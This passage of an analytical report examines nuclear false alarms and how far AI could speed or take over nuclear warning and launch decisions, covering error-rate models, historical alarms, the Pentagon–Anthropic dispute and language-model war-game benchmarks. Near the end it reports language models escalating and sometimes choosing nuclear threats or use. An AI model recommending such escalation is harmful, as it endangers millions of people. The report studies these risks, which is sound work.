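| Missiles from Russia to US silos | 20.5 | Under 0.01% | 3% |
| Submarine missile to Washington, usual arc | 6 | 5% | 37% |
| Missile from Pakistan to New Delhi, usual arc | 4 | 14% | 51% |
| Submarine missile to Washington, depressed trajectory | 3 | 22% | 61% |

The argument that speed causes error is weak for an apparent Russian attack on the silos, as long as the president uses all the time available. It is much stronger for missiles with short flight times. The risk of error depends only on the ratio of the time available to the time needed to expose a false alarm, so halving the time needed helps exactly as much as doubling the time available.

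The assumption that alarms that have been open for a while are no harder to clear than new ones is probably too optimistic, because officers clear the easy ones first. If nine alarms in ten take an average of one minute and the rest average 11, the overall average is still two minutes, but 4 per cent of alarms outlast ten minutes, six times as many as under the original assumption. Extra minutes also help less. Going from three minutes to ten cuts the unresolved share only from 12 per cent to 4, because most of the alarms still open after three minutes are hard ones.

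### Published models

A leader facing an unresolved alarm can always decide to wait, so a model of the risk of mistaken war needs three numbers: how often serious false alarms occur, what share of them outlast the time available, and how often a leader would launch while an alarm was unresolved. With 2.7 serious alarms a year, 8 per cent unresolved and a 1 per cent chance of launching, the model gives one mistaken war in about 460 years. If the chance of launching is 10 per cent, it gives one in about 46 years. The alarm rate comes from records and the unresolved share from a rough model, but the chance of launching is a guess.

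Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concentrated on the first two. They treated false alarms as random events and asked how likely it was that one would arise during a crisis and last longer than the time available for a decision. They considered the danger small in normal times but serious in a long crisis, especially if weapons with short flight times and launch on warning left leaders only a few minutes. The numbers used above give a similar result. A 30-day crisis would have about a 20 per cent chance of producing at least one serious false alarm. If leaders had three minutes to recognise an alarm as false, the chance of at least one going unresolved in that time would be about 5 per cent. If the strain of the crisis made serious false alarms ten times as frequent, that chance would rise to nearly 40 per cent.

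*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models both countries to estimate the yearly probability of such a war. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must all happen for a disaster to occur, and assigns each event a range of probabilities instead of a single value. It considers one case in which leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time and another in which they might do so only during a crisis. The estimates run from a small fraction of 1 per cent a year to several per cent.

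That range is too wide to say whether the danger is tolerable. Much of the uncertainty is about how likely a leader would be to launch, for which there is no direct evidence. The models are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a war. In the models, for example, keeping submarines far from an opponent's coast reduces the risk even if no faulty chips are repaired, because it gives officers more time before the leader has to act.

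### When both sides are watching

Most of these calculations treat one country's alarms in isolation. But each country takes precautions when it gets a warning, and the other country's sensors and spies may notice those precautions.

In the 1950s and 1960s, some American bombers were always in the air with nuclear weapons. By 1980 the Pentagon kept them on the ground, because it trusted the warning system to give crews time to take off. Harold Brown explained to Carter that this required raising the bombers' alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely it looked. Crews therefore started their engines in less than two minutes, before anyone had finished checking the data. Afterwards Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions.

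After the June alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own systems and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, one official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Suppose each precaution by one side leads, on average, to r new precautions by the other. If r is less than 1, a false alarm that prompts one precaution leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − r) precautions, including the first. That total is about 1.1 when r is 0.1 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the exchange no longer tends to die out on its own. Presumably r is low when neither side expects war and much higher when both do.

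A chain of this kind also weakens the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers exposed the alarms as false by finding that the sensors had detected nothing. If the other side has responded by getting its own bombers into the air, the sensors will detect them. If such a sign is ten times as common before an attack as at other times, it raises the chance of an attack in the crisis row of the earlier table from 12 per cent to 58 per cent. Even if the first alarm was an error, the evidence that follows it is genuine, and more sensors would only confirm it.

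The historical record contains parts of such a chain but not a complete one. In March 1980, Soviet training launches led Strategic Air Command to change its readiness and the president's command plane to start moving. In November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret complaint about the danger of false alarms, but only after American newspapers had reported the NORAD alert. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert, and there is no sign that Soviet forces reacted. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could hardly blame Moscow for worrying. Both men could be right, since the Soviet government could have been worried and also used that worry as propaganda.

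### An experiment with volunteers as president

Duty officers handled all the American alarms, so the record provides little evidence of how a president would decide. Sharon Weiner, of American University in Washington, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg, investigated this with a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit. A volunteer wearing a headset plays the president. Officials report incoming Russian missiles and present a few prepared options for retaliation, with estimates of how many people each would kill. The volunteer has about 15 minutes to choose while the advisers talk.

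According to press accounts, roughly nine in ten of about 80 participants chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is troubling because a president in that position could not be certain the attack was real. The result suggests that people given a list of attack options under pressure tend to pick one, even though they could also choose to do nothing.

The result is weaker evidence about the effect of the shortage of time than about the effect of the briefing. To show that the shortage of time was to blame, the experiment would have to give some participants the same briefing but several hours to decide, then compare their choices with those of the others. The volunteers might have retaliated just as often with a day to think, either because they believed that deterrence required it or because nearly all the options they received were attacks. They were also not presidents, had not spent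 years thinking about such a decision, and knew that nobody would die. Real stakes might make a president more cautious or more frightened.

### Whether catching every alarm proves the system safe

People caught every one of these alarms before anyone launched a weapon. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the electronic failure. A columnist for the defence website Warrior Maven cites their report in calling later claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, and stresses that no warning ever led to a missile attack conference.

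The false alarm of June 1980 does not seem to have brought nuclear war close. The errors were crude, officers recognised them as false within minutes, and many more people would have had to be fooled before a launch. Writers who say nuclear war was minutes away that night are wrong about how the warning system worked.

The record of false alarms that ended safely is weak evidence about future ones, because a run of successes puts only a loose limit on the chance of failure. If each of the 147 possible threats had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been about one chance in 20 of getting through them all. Most of those were also easy cases, which tell us little about the hard ones. There were only four threat assessment conferences, and even if half of all such alarms ended in disaster, the chance of surviving four would be one in 16. Nobody believes the risk was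 anywhere near that high, but the reason is what we know about the procedures rather than the number of alarms survived.

The record is also limited as evidence of good judgement, because no alarm has tested whether officers would recognise a real attack. Officers clearly did examine the warnings and had good reasons for dismissing them. But since no attack was ever under way, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would also have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray errors. Harold Brown likewise told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

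Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same events could have gone worse. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officers might have been jumpier if the false display had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of how they had designed the system, a criticism supported by the failed repair of June 1980.

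The strength of the third premise depends on who has to decide and what they must decide. Duty officers have a good record of recognising false alarms within a few minutes, at least in calm times and with independent sensors to compare. That counts against a general claim that people cannot judge warnings quickly. The case for the premise is stronger for a leader who must choose whether to retaliate while the evidence is still unclear. After the radar alarm of October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski that the White House could have put him and the president on the line instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made". A faster connection would not have helped because they lacked a second radar track and could only wait to see whether one appeared.

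## Which steps machines could take and how much time each would save

The steps that software could take over range from discarding a false radar track, which an operator can restore, to ordering a nuclear strike, which nobody can recall once the missiles are launched. The time saved varies just as widely, and saving a minute on one step gives the president an extra minute only if everyone else was waiting for that step. In the schedule worked out earlier for a Russian attack on the American silos, the president has 11.5 minutes to decide. Few of the other steps have published timings, so the savings estimated here rest on mostly generous assumptions.

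### From a heat signal to a predicted target

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for an arms control group in Washington, describes the American warning system as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results. Detecting a launch and getting the report to NORAD takes up to two minutes. Software cannot detect a missile before its engines give off heat, so faster processing might save only half a minute. Operators can discard a bad signal at this stage, although in June 1980 Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft within two minutes of a false warning.

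The next step is to classify the object by working out whether it is a missile and whether it threatens anyone. Warning crews have three minutes for this. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and to search sensor readings for patterns that suggest faulty equipment. Software that checked only the sensors would have missed the faulty chip of June 1980, which corrupted messages at a later stage of the warning system.

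If such tools cut the crews' three minutes to one, they would save two minutes, and an officer would still need the remaining minute to read and judge the result. Agahi points out that recognising a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context. For example, the Soviet training launches of March 1980 used real missiles, so even a perfect classifier that correctly identified them would not have shown whether they were a threat.

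Merging data from different sensors happens in the same three minutes, so the two savings cannot be added together. NORAD's analysts already combine reports with the help of computers. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software that would do far more of this. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. That limit covers only the computing, and an officer would still have to decide whether to believe the result.

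Computers already predict where warheads will land, and a faster computer would not do it much sooner because the missile's engines have to stop first. Better software could narrow the area at risk, which would give the president more information without adding time to decide. The predictions tend to become more accurate as the sensors collect more data, though perhaps too late for the president's decision.

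### Reaching the president and preparing options

The schedule allows five minutes to get the president onto the conference, starting when the crews finish their assessment. An automatic system could start calling as soon as a possible attack was detected, while the crews were still checking. That would save three minutes, more than any of the analysis tools would, and it would not require artificial intelligence. A mistaken call is easy to end, but officers had to judge about two possible threats a week in 1979 and 1980, and a president called that often might stop hurrying to answer.

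Starting the calls early would also make faster analysis nearly useless in this schedule. If the calls start at minute 2, the president joins at minute 7, two minutes after the crews are ready. Cutting the crews' work from three minutes to one would only make them wait longer.

Planners prepare the main options in advance, and the briefing may last less than a minute, so machines could save very little time at this step. They might be more useful in helping the president choose. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests that software could recommend options and identify targets that matter less to the president's aims or that other weapons have already destroyed. Drawing up a new plan can take hours or days. If software could draft a sound one in minutes, the president might be able to order a smaller strike that planners had not prepared.

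Mistakes in a ranking would be hard to catch because the president would see the options at the top of the list and have no time to ask what the software had left out, or why. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told reporters that having a person in the decision loop is not enough, because it is unclear how far the machine will influence that person (*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

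### Sending the order and changing targets

Preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. Software that filled in the message and sent it by every route at once might save a minute. This would be the most dangerous minute to save, because a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. Machines could also replace the launch crews and save perhaps another minute, but that would remove the rule that two people must act.

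Artificial intelligence may do more to make communication links reliable than to make them faster, and getting an order through a damaged network may matter more than sending it a minute earlier. The satellites that now carry protected messages to the forces are due for replacement by the 2030s. Hays writes that the new system's design allows AI to be added later, which could spot faults and adapt the links during an attack.

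Retargeting means giving a weapon a new target. The schedule allots no time to it because the president chooses among prepared options, so automating it would save no time before impact. It could save much more time in a longer war. Vaddi gives the example of a missile launcher that moves around a forest. If the intelligence is out of date, the United States might use two or three nuclear weapons where one would have been enough. Operators can correct a wrong target only before launch.

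He also imagines that, perhaps 30 years from now, a president could approve one broad option for using nuclear weapons and leave autonomous weapons already in the region to find the targets, which would determine much of what the order meant in practice. No American nuclear weapon works this way today.

### Handing over the decision

A machine that chose whether to retaliate would save the whole 11.5 minutes, but no person could use that time to think. It would also need no conference or briefing, so it could meet deadlines that a president cannot. In a 15-minute submarine attack on the silos, the warning crews finish at minute 5 and the missiles need another 7.5 minutes to get clear. A machine could launch them with 2.5 minutes to spare, while a president with the usual delays would be 3.5 minutes late.

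Acting faster helps much less in an attack from Russia. A machine that acted as soon as the crews finished would order the launch at minute 5, about ten minutes before the radars could confirm that any missiles were coming. It could instead wait until minute 22.5 and use the radar data, but a president could do the same.

| Step | Minutes in the schedule | Most a machine might save | Could someone correct an error? |
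| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a launch | 2 | 0.5 | Yes, by discarding the signal |
| Classifying it and merging sensor data | 3 | 2 | Yes, if officers can still see the separate sensors |
| Predicting targets | None of its own | 0 | Yes, as more data arrive |
| Connecting the conference | 5 | 3 | Yes, by ending the call |
| Preparing and ranking options | 1 | Under 1 | Only if someone notices before the order |
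| Formatting and sending the order | 2 | 1 | Almost certainly not |
| Retargeting | None | 0 | Until launch |
| Deciding | 11.5 | 11.5, all of them the president's | Not after launch |

### What the savings add up to

If the United States adopted the changes that help most and left the decision with the president, satellites would report half a minute sooner, calls to the president would start at once, and the order would go out a minute faster. The briefing would stay at one minute, which is already short enough. The president could begin deciding at minute 7.5 and would have until minute 23.5. That leaves 16 minutes instead of 11.5, and most of the gain comes from calling earlier.

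Better machines would not change the incoming warheads' flight time. Satellites would still need about 1.5 minutes to report a launch, and the last American missile would still need 2.5 minutes to fly clear. The last column of the table assumes that every other step takes no time. For attacks on a capital, only the 1.5 minutes remain, because the order has to get out before impact but the missiles do not have to fly clear by then.

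| Attack | Flight time | Decision time now | With the savings | If every other step took no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia to US silos | 30 | 11.5 | 16 | 26 |
| Submarine to US silos | 15 | −3.5 | 1 | 11 |
| Submarine to Washington, usual arc | 10 | −3 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Submarine to Washington, depressed trajectory | 7 | −6 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| Pakistan to New Delhi, depressed trajectory | 5 | −8 | −3.5 | 3.5 |

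The time savings leave the president the most comfortable margin in the cases that already allow the most time. In two cases where a decision would otherwise be impossible, they make one barely possible by leaving 60 to 90 seconds for it. They are not enough for the shortest missile flights.

Faster analysis matters little in this table because the president takes longer to reach the phone, but it matters more if the president waits for the radars to confirm the attack. In that case the president is already on the line at minute 15, waiting for NORAD to revise its assessment. Cutting that revision from three minutes to one would raise the decision time from 3.5 minutes to 5.5, and a faster order would raise it to 6.5.

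Better analysis might also expose false alarms sooner. In the simple model used earlier, halving the average time to recognise a false alarm from six minutes to three would cut the share that still look real after six minutes from 37 per cent to 14 per cent. Faster recognition is probably the best argument for using artificial intelligence in the warning system, provided that it identifies false alarms at least as well as officers do.

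### What the United States uses now

Hays separates the parts of the command system that have nuclear certification from those that do not. Certification is a formal process, with secret rules, to make sure that equipment performs exactly as intended even in an extreme crisis. The main infrared warning satellites, the protected communications satellites and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions are all certified. Many of the newer satellites in low orbit may contribute warning data without being certified, and Hays asks how officers should weigh that data against a report from a certified satellite. He asks the same about software that combines the two.

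Officials describe artificial intelligence in the certified system mostly as a plan. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting it in the nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the gap remained. In *STRATCOM*, a report on the command's 2026 symposium, Salem writes that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's simultaneous tasks. This could mean putting AI into the nuclear system or only into other parts of the military.

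Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote a 2024 study of the subject, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some projects, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattacks, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Scharre and Depp were judging priorities from outside the government, and secret programmes could differ, but their account fits the Pentagon's public statements and purchases.

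Much of the known activity involves tools that are separate from the nuclear system but related to it, or that could supply it with information. The Defense Innovation Unit's request does not describe its software as part of nuclear command, but the software would produce missile warnings. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman missile maintenance data, which is scattered across about 60 disconnected systems. That interface would handle data about nuclear weapons but would not be part of the launch process.

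The boundary between nuclear and non-nuclear tools may become harder to see. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its forces in a single command network includes connecting NC3 to that network. The strategy also relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. An AI tool with no nuclear role could then shape what officers in the nuclear system see.

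The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* says American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The article attributes this account to the Pentagon and quotes an expert who said an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. The Western Journal is partisan and gives few details, so the story deserves caution. If the account is right, it shows how an uncertified tool might do harm, since nuclear certification would not normally cover an analyst's chatbot.

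### Whether the saved minutes would last

Vaddi argues that detecting an attack faster might give a president time for "a more prudent decision", including the choice to ride it out. Merging intelligence by hand may take only a few minutes longer, he says, but those minutes matter a lot. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who appears with him, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He wants AI throughout the warning system but wants a person to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons.

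The objection is that militaries usually use the time they save. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes him as saying the tools let commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". People still decided what to shoot, but they used the saved time to act sooner.

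Similarly, better warning let the Pentagon keep the nuclear bombers on the ground, but crews then had to react to every alarm before officers finished checking it.

Neither example applies neatly to the president's decision. In a conventional battle, a commander may gain something by striking first. A president facing a Russian attack gains almost nothing by ordering a launch at minute 12 instead of minute 22, and would have to decide without the radar report. The warheads' flight time sets the deadline, and better software does not make it earlier. Officials could still lose the time saved if they expected an answer as soon as the screen showed a recommendation, or filled the extra minutes with more procedure. A written rule that the president need not answer before the last safe moment would help protect the time saved.

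A country's rivals may lose time even if its own leader gains some. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, describes a review of more than a hundred Chinese studies. The researchers fear that American AI could find and track China's missiles well enough for a surprise strike to destroy them, and that this could cut Beijing's decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They think China would have to choose between launching on warning and risking its whole arsenal.

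Al Bayan gives no calculation for the 90 seconds, and algorithms do not make missiles fly faster. The figure would make more sense if it were measured from when Chinese leaders learned that the United States had located their missiles and might be about to fire. Even if the number is exaggerated, the fear could push China further towards launch on warning, which would make its false alarms more dangerous to everyone, including the United States.

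### Predictions before any launch

Software that predicts an attack could start the process before any missile is launched. American officers use the phrase "left of launch" for measures against a missile at that stage, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo from the heads of the Army and the Navy. The article warns that AI could now make such measures more tempting by giving planners what looks like precise knowledge of a coming attack.

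The company Rhombus Power has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The New Republic reports that the company's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The predictions covered all sorts of events, and the total doesn't measure how hard they were to predict. Suppose a system flagged 78 per cent of coming attacks and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the days without one. On a crisis day when the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent, a flag would raise it to about 0.36 per cent. In the extreme crisis, a flag would raise it from 1 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 would have raised the chance to 12 per cent and 58 per cent in the same two situations.

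A weak signal might justify a phone call. If the call put the president on a secure line with the options already explained, it would save the six minutes for convening and briefing, which is more than all the automation after launch would save. The signal might also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say their system once identified activity at Pakistani bases that India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

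The same signal would be a very bad reason to strike first. A leader who attacked on a prediction would have no satellite report, radar track or explosion to confirm it, and the other side might never have launched its missiles. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, says it would be especially destabilising for countries to use AI widely to find and continuously watch one another's nuclear forces. A government watched this way has reason to fear a strike whenever it moves a missile, even if the move is only for safety.

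### Missile defence

Missile defence is the strongest case for letting a machine act without waiting for a person, because an interceptor has to reach the incoming missile before it lands. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. His example concerned Golden Dome, President Trump's planned defence system with weapons in space. A missile takes far longer than 90 seconds to fly from China to the United States, so he may have meant the brief period in which a particular interceptor could hit it.

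Michael argued that a human operator might be unable to tell the target apart by eye, and that automatic interception would carry little risk because it happens in space. He is right that a mistake usually does much less harm than it would in retaliation. Firing at a false target wastes an interceptor, which matters when interceptors are scarce, but it does not destroy a city. The harm could be greater if the interceptor hit a satellite, or if another country mistook a large interceptor's rocket for an attacking missile, as Russian radar operators did with the Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

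The case became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether those terms would stop the military from using Claude against missiles headed for the United States.

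Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dating it to early December 2025 and describing the weapons as hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying a Washington Post report, placed it in January 2026 and described an intercontinental ballistic missile. Both reported similar accounts from the government side, in which Amodei replied that the Pentagon could contact Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

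Michael's later account supports the company on that last point. He said Anthropic had offered him exceptions for the missile example and for drone swarms, but that he could not predict 20 years of uses and did not want to negotiate them one at a time. His account does not settle what Amodei said in the meeting, but it suggests that by the end both sides accepted AI in missile defence and disagreed about who should set the limits on other uses. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, and the company said it would sue.

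None of this was about launching nuclear weapons, and in the same weeks a senior defence official said that no policy under consideration would let AI decide to use them. But missile defence and nuclear warning share some sensors, and the software the Defense Innovation Unit asked for is supposed to send alerts both to people and directly to other machines. A false track that triggered an interceptor launch could also appear on NORAD's screens. Officers there might then see an automatic defence already firing and take it as evidence that the attack was real, although the same error had caused both the track and the firing.

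## How reliably machines can judge an attack

The fourth premise of the argument for delegation is that machines could do some of the steps faster than people and at least as reliably. The claim about speed is easy to accept, since a program can compare sensor readings in seconds. Reliability is harder to judge because governments do not appear to have published how often their warning software raises false alarms, and nobody can measure how often it would miss a real attack.

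### Training without examples

Most of the proposed tools use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following a programmer's rules. Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against a right answer they know independently. Lin adds that nobody can read a program's reasons from the vast set of numbers it has learned. An officer who disagreed with the program could not find out why it had reached its answer.

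Warning satellites have detected rocket launches since the 1970s, and most of those rockets were later identified, so a program can learn what a launch looks like. But no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so the records contain no nuclear attack, and every nuclear alarm in them is false. A program trained only on these records could get a perfect score by always answering "no attack".

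Designers therefore have to simulate attacks. They choose how many missiles to include, when and where the missiles appear, and which sensors are still working. A program that passes these tests can recognise the attacks its designers imagined, but a real enemy might attack differently.

Officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, and they also train on simulations. The difference, in Lin's view, is that people can sometimes guess at things beyond what they know, while AI depends entirely on data and explicit frameworks. Petrov made something like such a guess in 1983 when he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. Lin's contrast fits a program trained only on sensor data better than it fits language models, which are trained on a wide range of text and could probably produce Petrov's argument. It is unclear whether they could judge when to rely on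 that argument. In 1995, Russian officers had good reason to take even a single missile seriously.

### Rare errors and constant watching

A warning system never stops looking, so even very rare errors add up. Suppose a program examines the combined sensor data every ten seconds and wrongly reports an attack once in a million looks. A year has 3,153,600 ten-second intervals, so the expected number of false alarms is:

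**3,153,600 × 0.000001 = 3.2 a year**

That is slightly more than the 2.7 serious alarms a year in 1979 and 1980, even though the program is right 99.9999 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

| The program is wrong once in | Looking every ten seconds | Looking every second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 looks | 315 false alarms a year | 3,154 a year |
| 1 million looks | 3.2 a year | 32 a year |
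| 1 billion looks | One in 317 years | One in 32 years |

Three false alarms a year may be acceptable if officers check each one, but not if the program can launch missiles itself. Officers in 1979 and 1980 judged about 98 possible threats a year, so a program that passed them only three false ones would help them greatly. If the program launched missiles on its own alarm, it would start a war within about four months.

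Showing that a program is good enough to act alone would take a very long time. If errors occur at random, engineers would need about 300 years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per century. Replaying old recordings or running simulations could speed this up, but the recordings cover only a few decades, and the simulations contain only the unusual events that someone thought to include.

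The example also treats each look as independent, but real errors tend to persist. Sunlight reflected off clouds for five minutes would produce 30 wrong readings in a row. The result would be fewer separate alarms, but more convincing ones. Making the program wait for several readings would not help much, because they would all come from the same reflection.

A second kind of sensor helps more, as long as its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose satellites and radars are each wrong once in a thousand looks. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million looks. But if 1 per cent of the errors have a shared cause, such as a fault in the software that merges the data, joint errors become about 11 times as common, and the 3.2 false alarms a year become 35.

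### War conditions and false signals

An error rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a war, when satellites might be missing, nuclear explosions might disturb the radars, and both sides might be firing conventional missiles. A program trained on peacetime data would tend to treat a silent satellite as broken, which in peacetime it almost certainly is, but in a war the silence might be the first sign of an attack. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but not sufficient.

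An enemy may also try to deceive the software. An error rate of one in a million covers only accidental errors, but an opponent who understood the program would look for an input that makes it fail and supply that input deliberately. A country planning an attack would want the program to miss it, while a third country, or a group that wanted two countries to fight, might want the program to report an attack that wasn't happening.

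Faking a launch for an infrared satellite would take an enormous source of heat, so a deceiver would more likely break into the computers that carry the data or target evidence that is easier to forge. Shanahan expects enemies to fabricate audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, and to use language models to write disinformation aimed at the people who watch for early signs of war. None of this would fool a radar, but the software that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would combine radar with live video and intelligence reports, which are easier to fake than a missile track. Adding sources would help the program catch mistakes, but it would also give an enemy more ways to mislead it.

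Shanahan is most concerned about errors that spread from one system to another. If a report passes through five tools, and each adds an uncaught error 1 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of reports will be wrong at the end. Leaders may also gain what he calls false confidence from several analyses that agree, not realising that all of them rest on one bad input or that AI had shaped them. He offers no measurements of how often such errors happen, and he accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from what happened before AI. His argument is a reason to test the connections between systems as well as each tool separately.

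### Past alarms that software might have caught

Software performs the same at three in the morning as at noon and can check every sensor every time, while a duty officer who has to sort through so many harmless events may start to skim. Shanahan himself lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among the possible benefits of AI.

A well-designed program might also have rejected several of the historical false alarms, perhaps faster than people did.

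| Alarm | What a program might have noticed | Why it might have failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1979 | A rocket body was about to fall out of orbit | Predictions of where such objects will fall are imprecise |
| November 1979 | The satellites and radars had detected nothing | It might have received only NORAD's false data |
| June 1980 | Command posts were seeing different numbers | The check that programmers added after 3 June failed within days |
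| September 1983 | The sun, clouds and satellite were in line for a reflection | Its designers might not have known about such reflections |
| January 1995 | Norway had announced a rocket launch | Someone had to enter the notice, and it never reached the radar crews |

Lin takes the opposite view of November 1979. He argues that an AI integrating all the warning data "would almost certainly have interpreted" the incident as a real attack. He reasons that a realistic training tape would contain all the sensor data expected in a real attack, so only someone who could look outside those data could tell that the warning was false.

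The records of that morning do not quite support this, because the data that reached officers directly from the sensors showed no attack. A program connected to the same direct feeds could have found the contradiction within seconds, but one that received data only from NORAD's computers would have had nothing to compare it with, and Lin's prediction would probably have come true. His example is therefore better evidence about where to connect the software than about whether software can judge a warning. It would be much stronger if a simulation or an intruder put consistent false data into all the feeds at once.

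The table makes machines look more reliable than it should because it relies on hindsight. Anyone who knows what caused a false alarm can describe a program that would have recognized it as false, but the next one may have a cause that nobody has seen. A program that readily dismisses alarms would also have a perfect record on these five cases. Lin thinks AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, but might also make false reports of an attack more likely.

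### Language models as crisis advisers

Even when a warning is correct, leaders still have to judge what the other side intends and decide how to respond. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to understand how a conflict might escalate. Its reason is that nuclear strategy is about anticipating an adversary's response in extreme and largely unprecedented situations. But the models' advice would be hard to test because there are so few precedents to check it against.

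Experiments on how language models behave began in earnest in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues ran war games between invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by a team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by varying the countries and adding sentences. It put each question five times to each of eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected about 380,000 answers.

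In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose among five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Threats to use them were much more common. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

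The models' answers were often inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That share was 13 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for DeepSeek. Some of this variation comes from the test's settings, which made the models' word choices partly random. Engineers could reduce the randomness to get steadier answers, but these would not necessarily be better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

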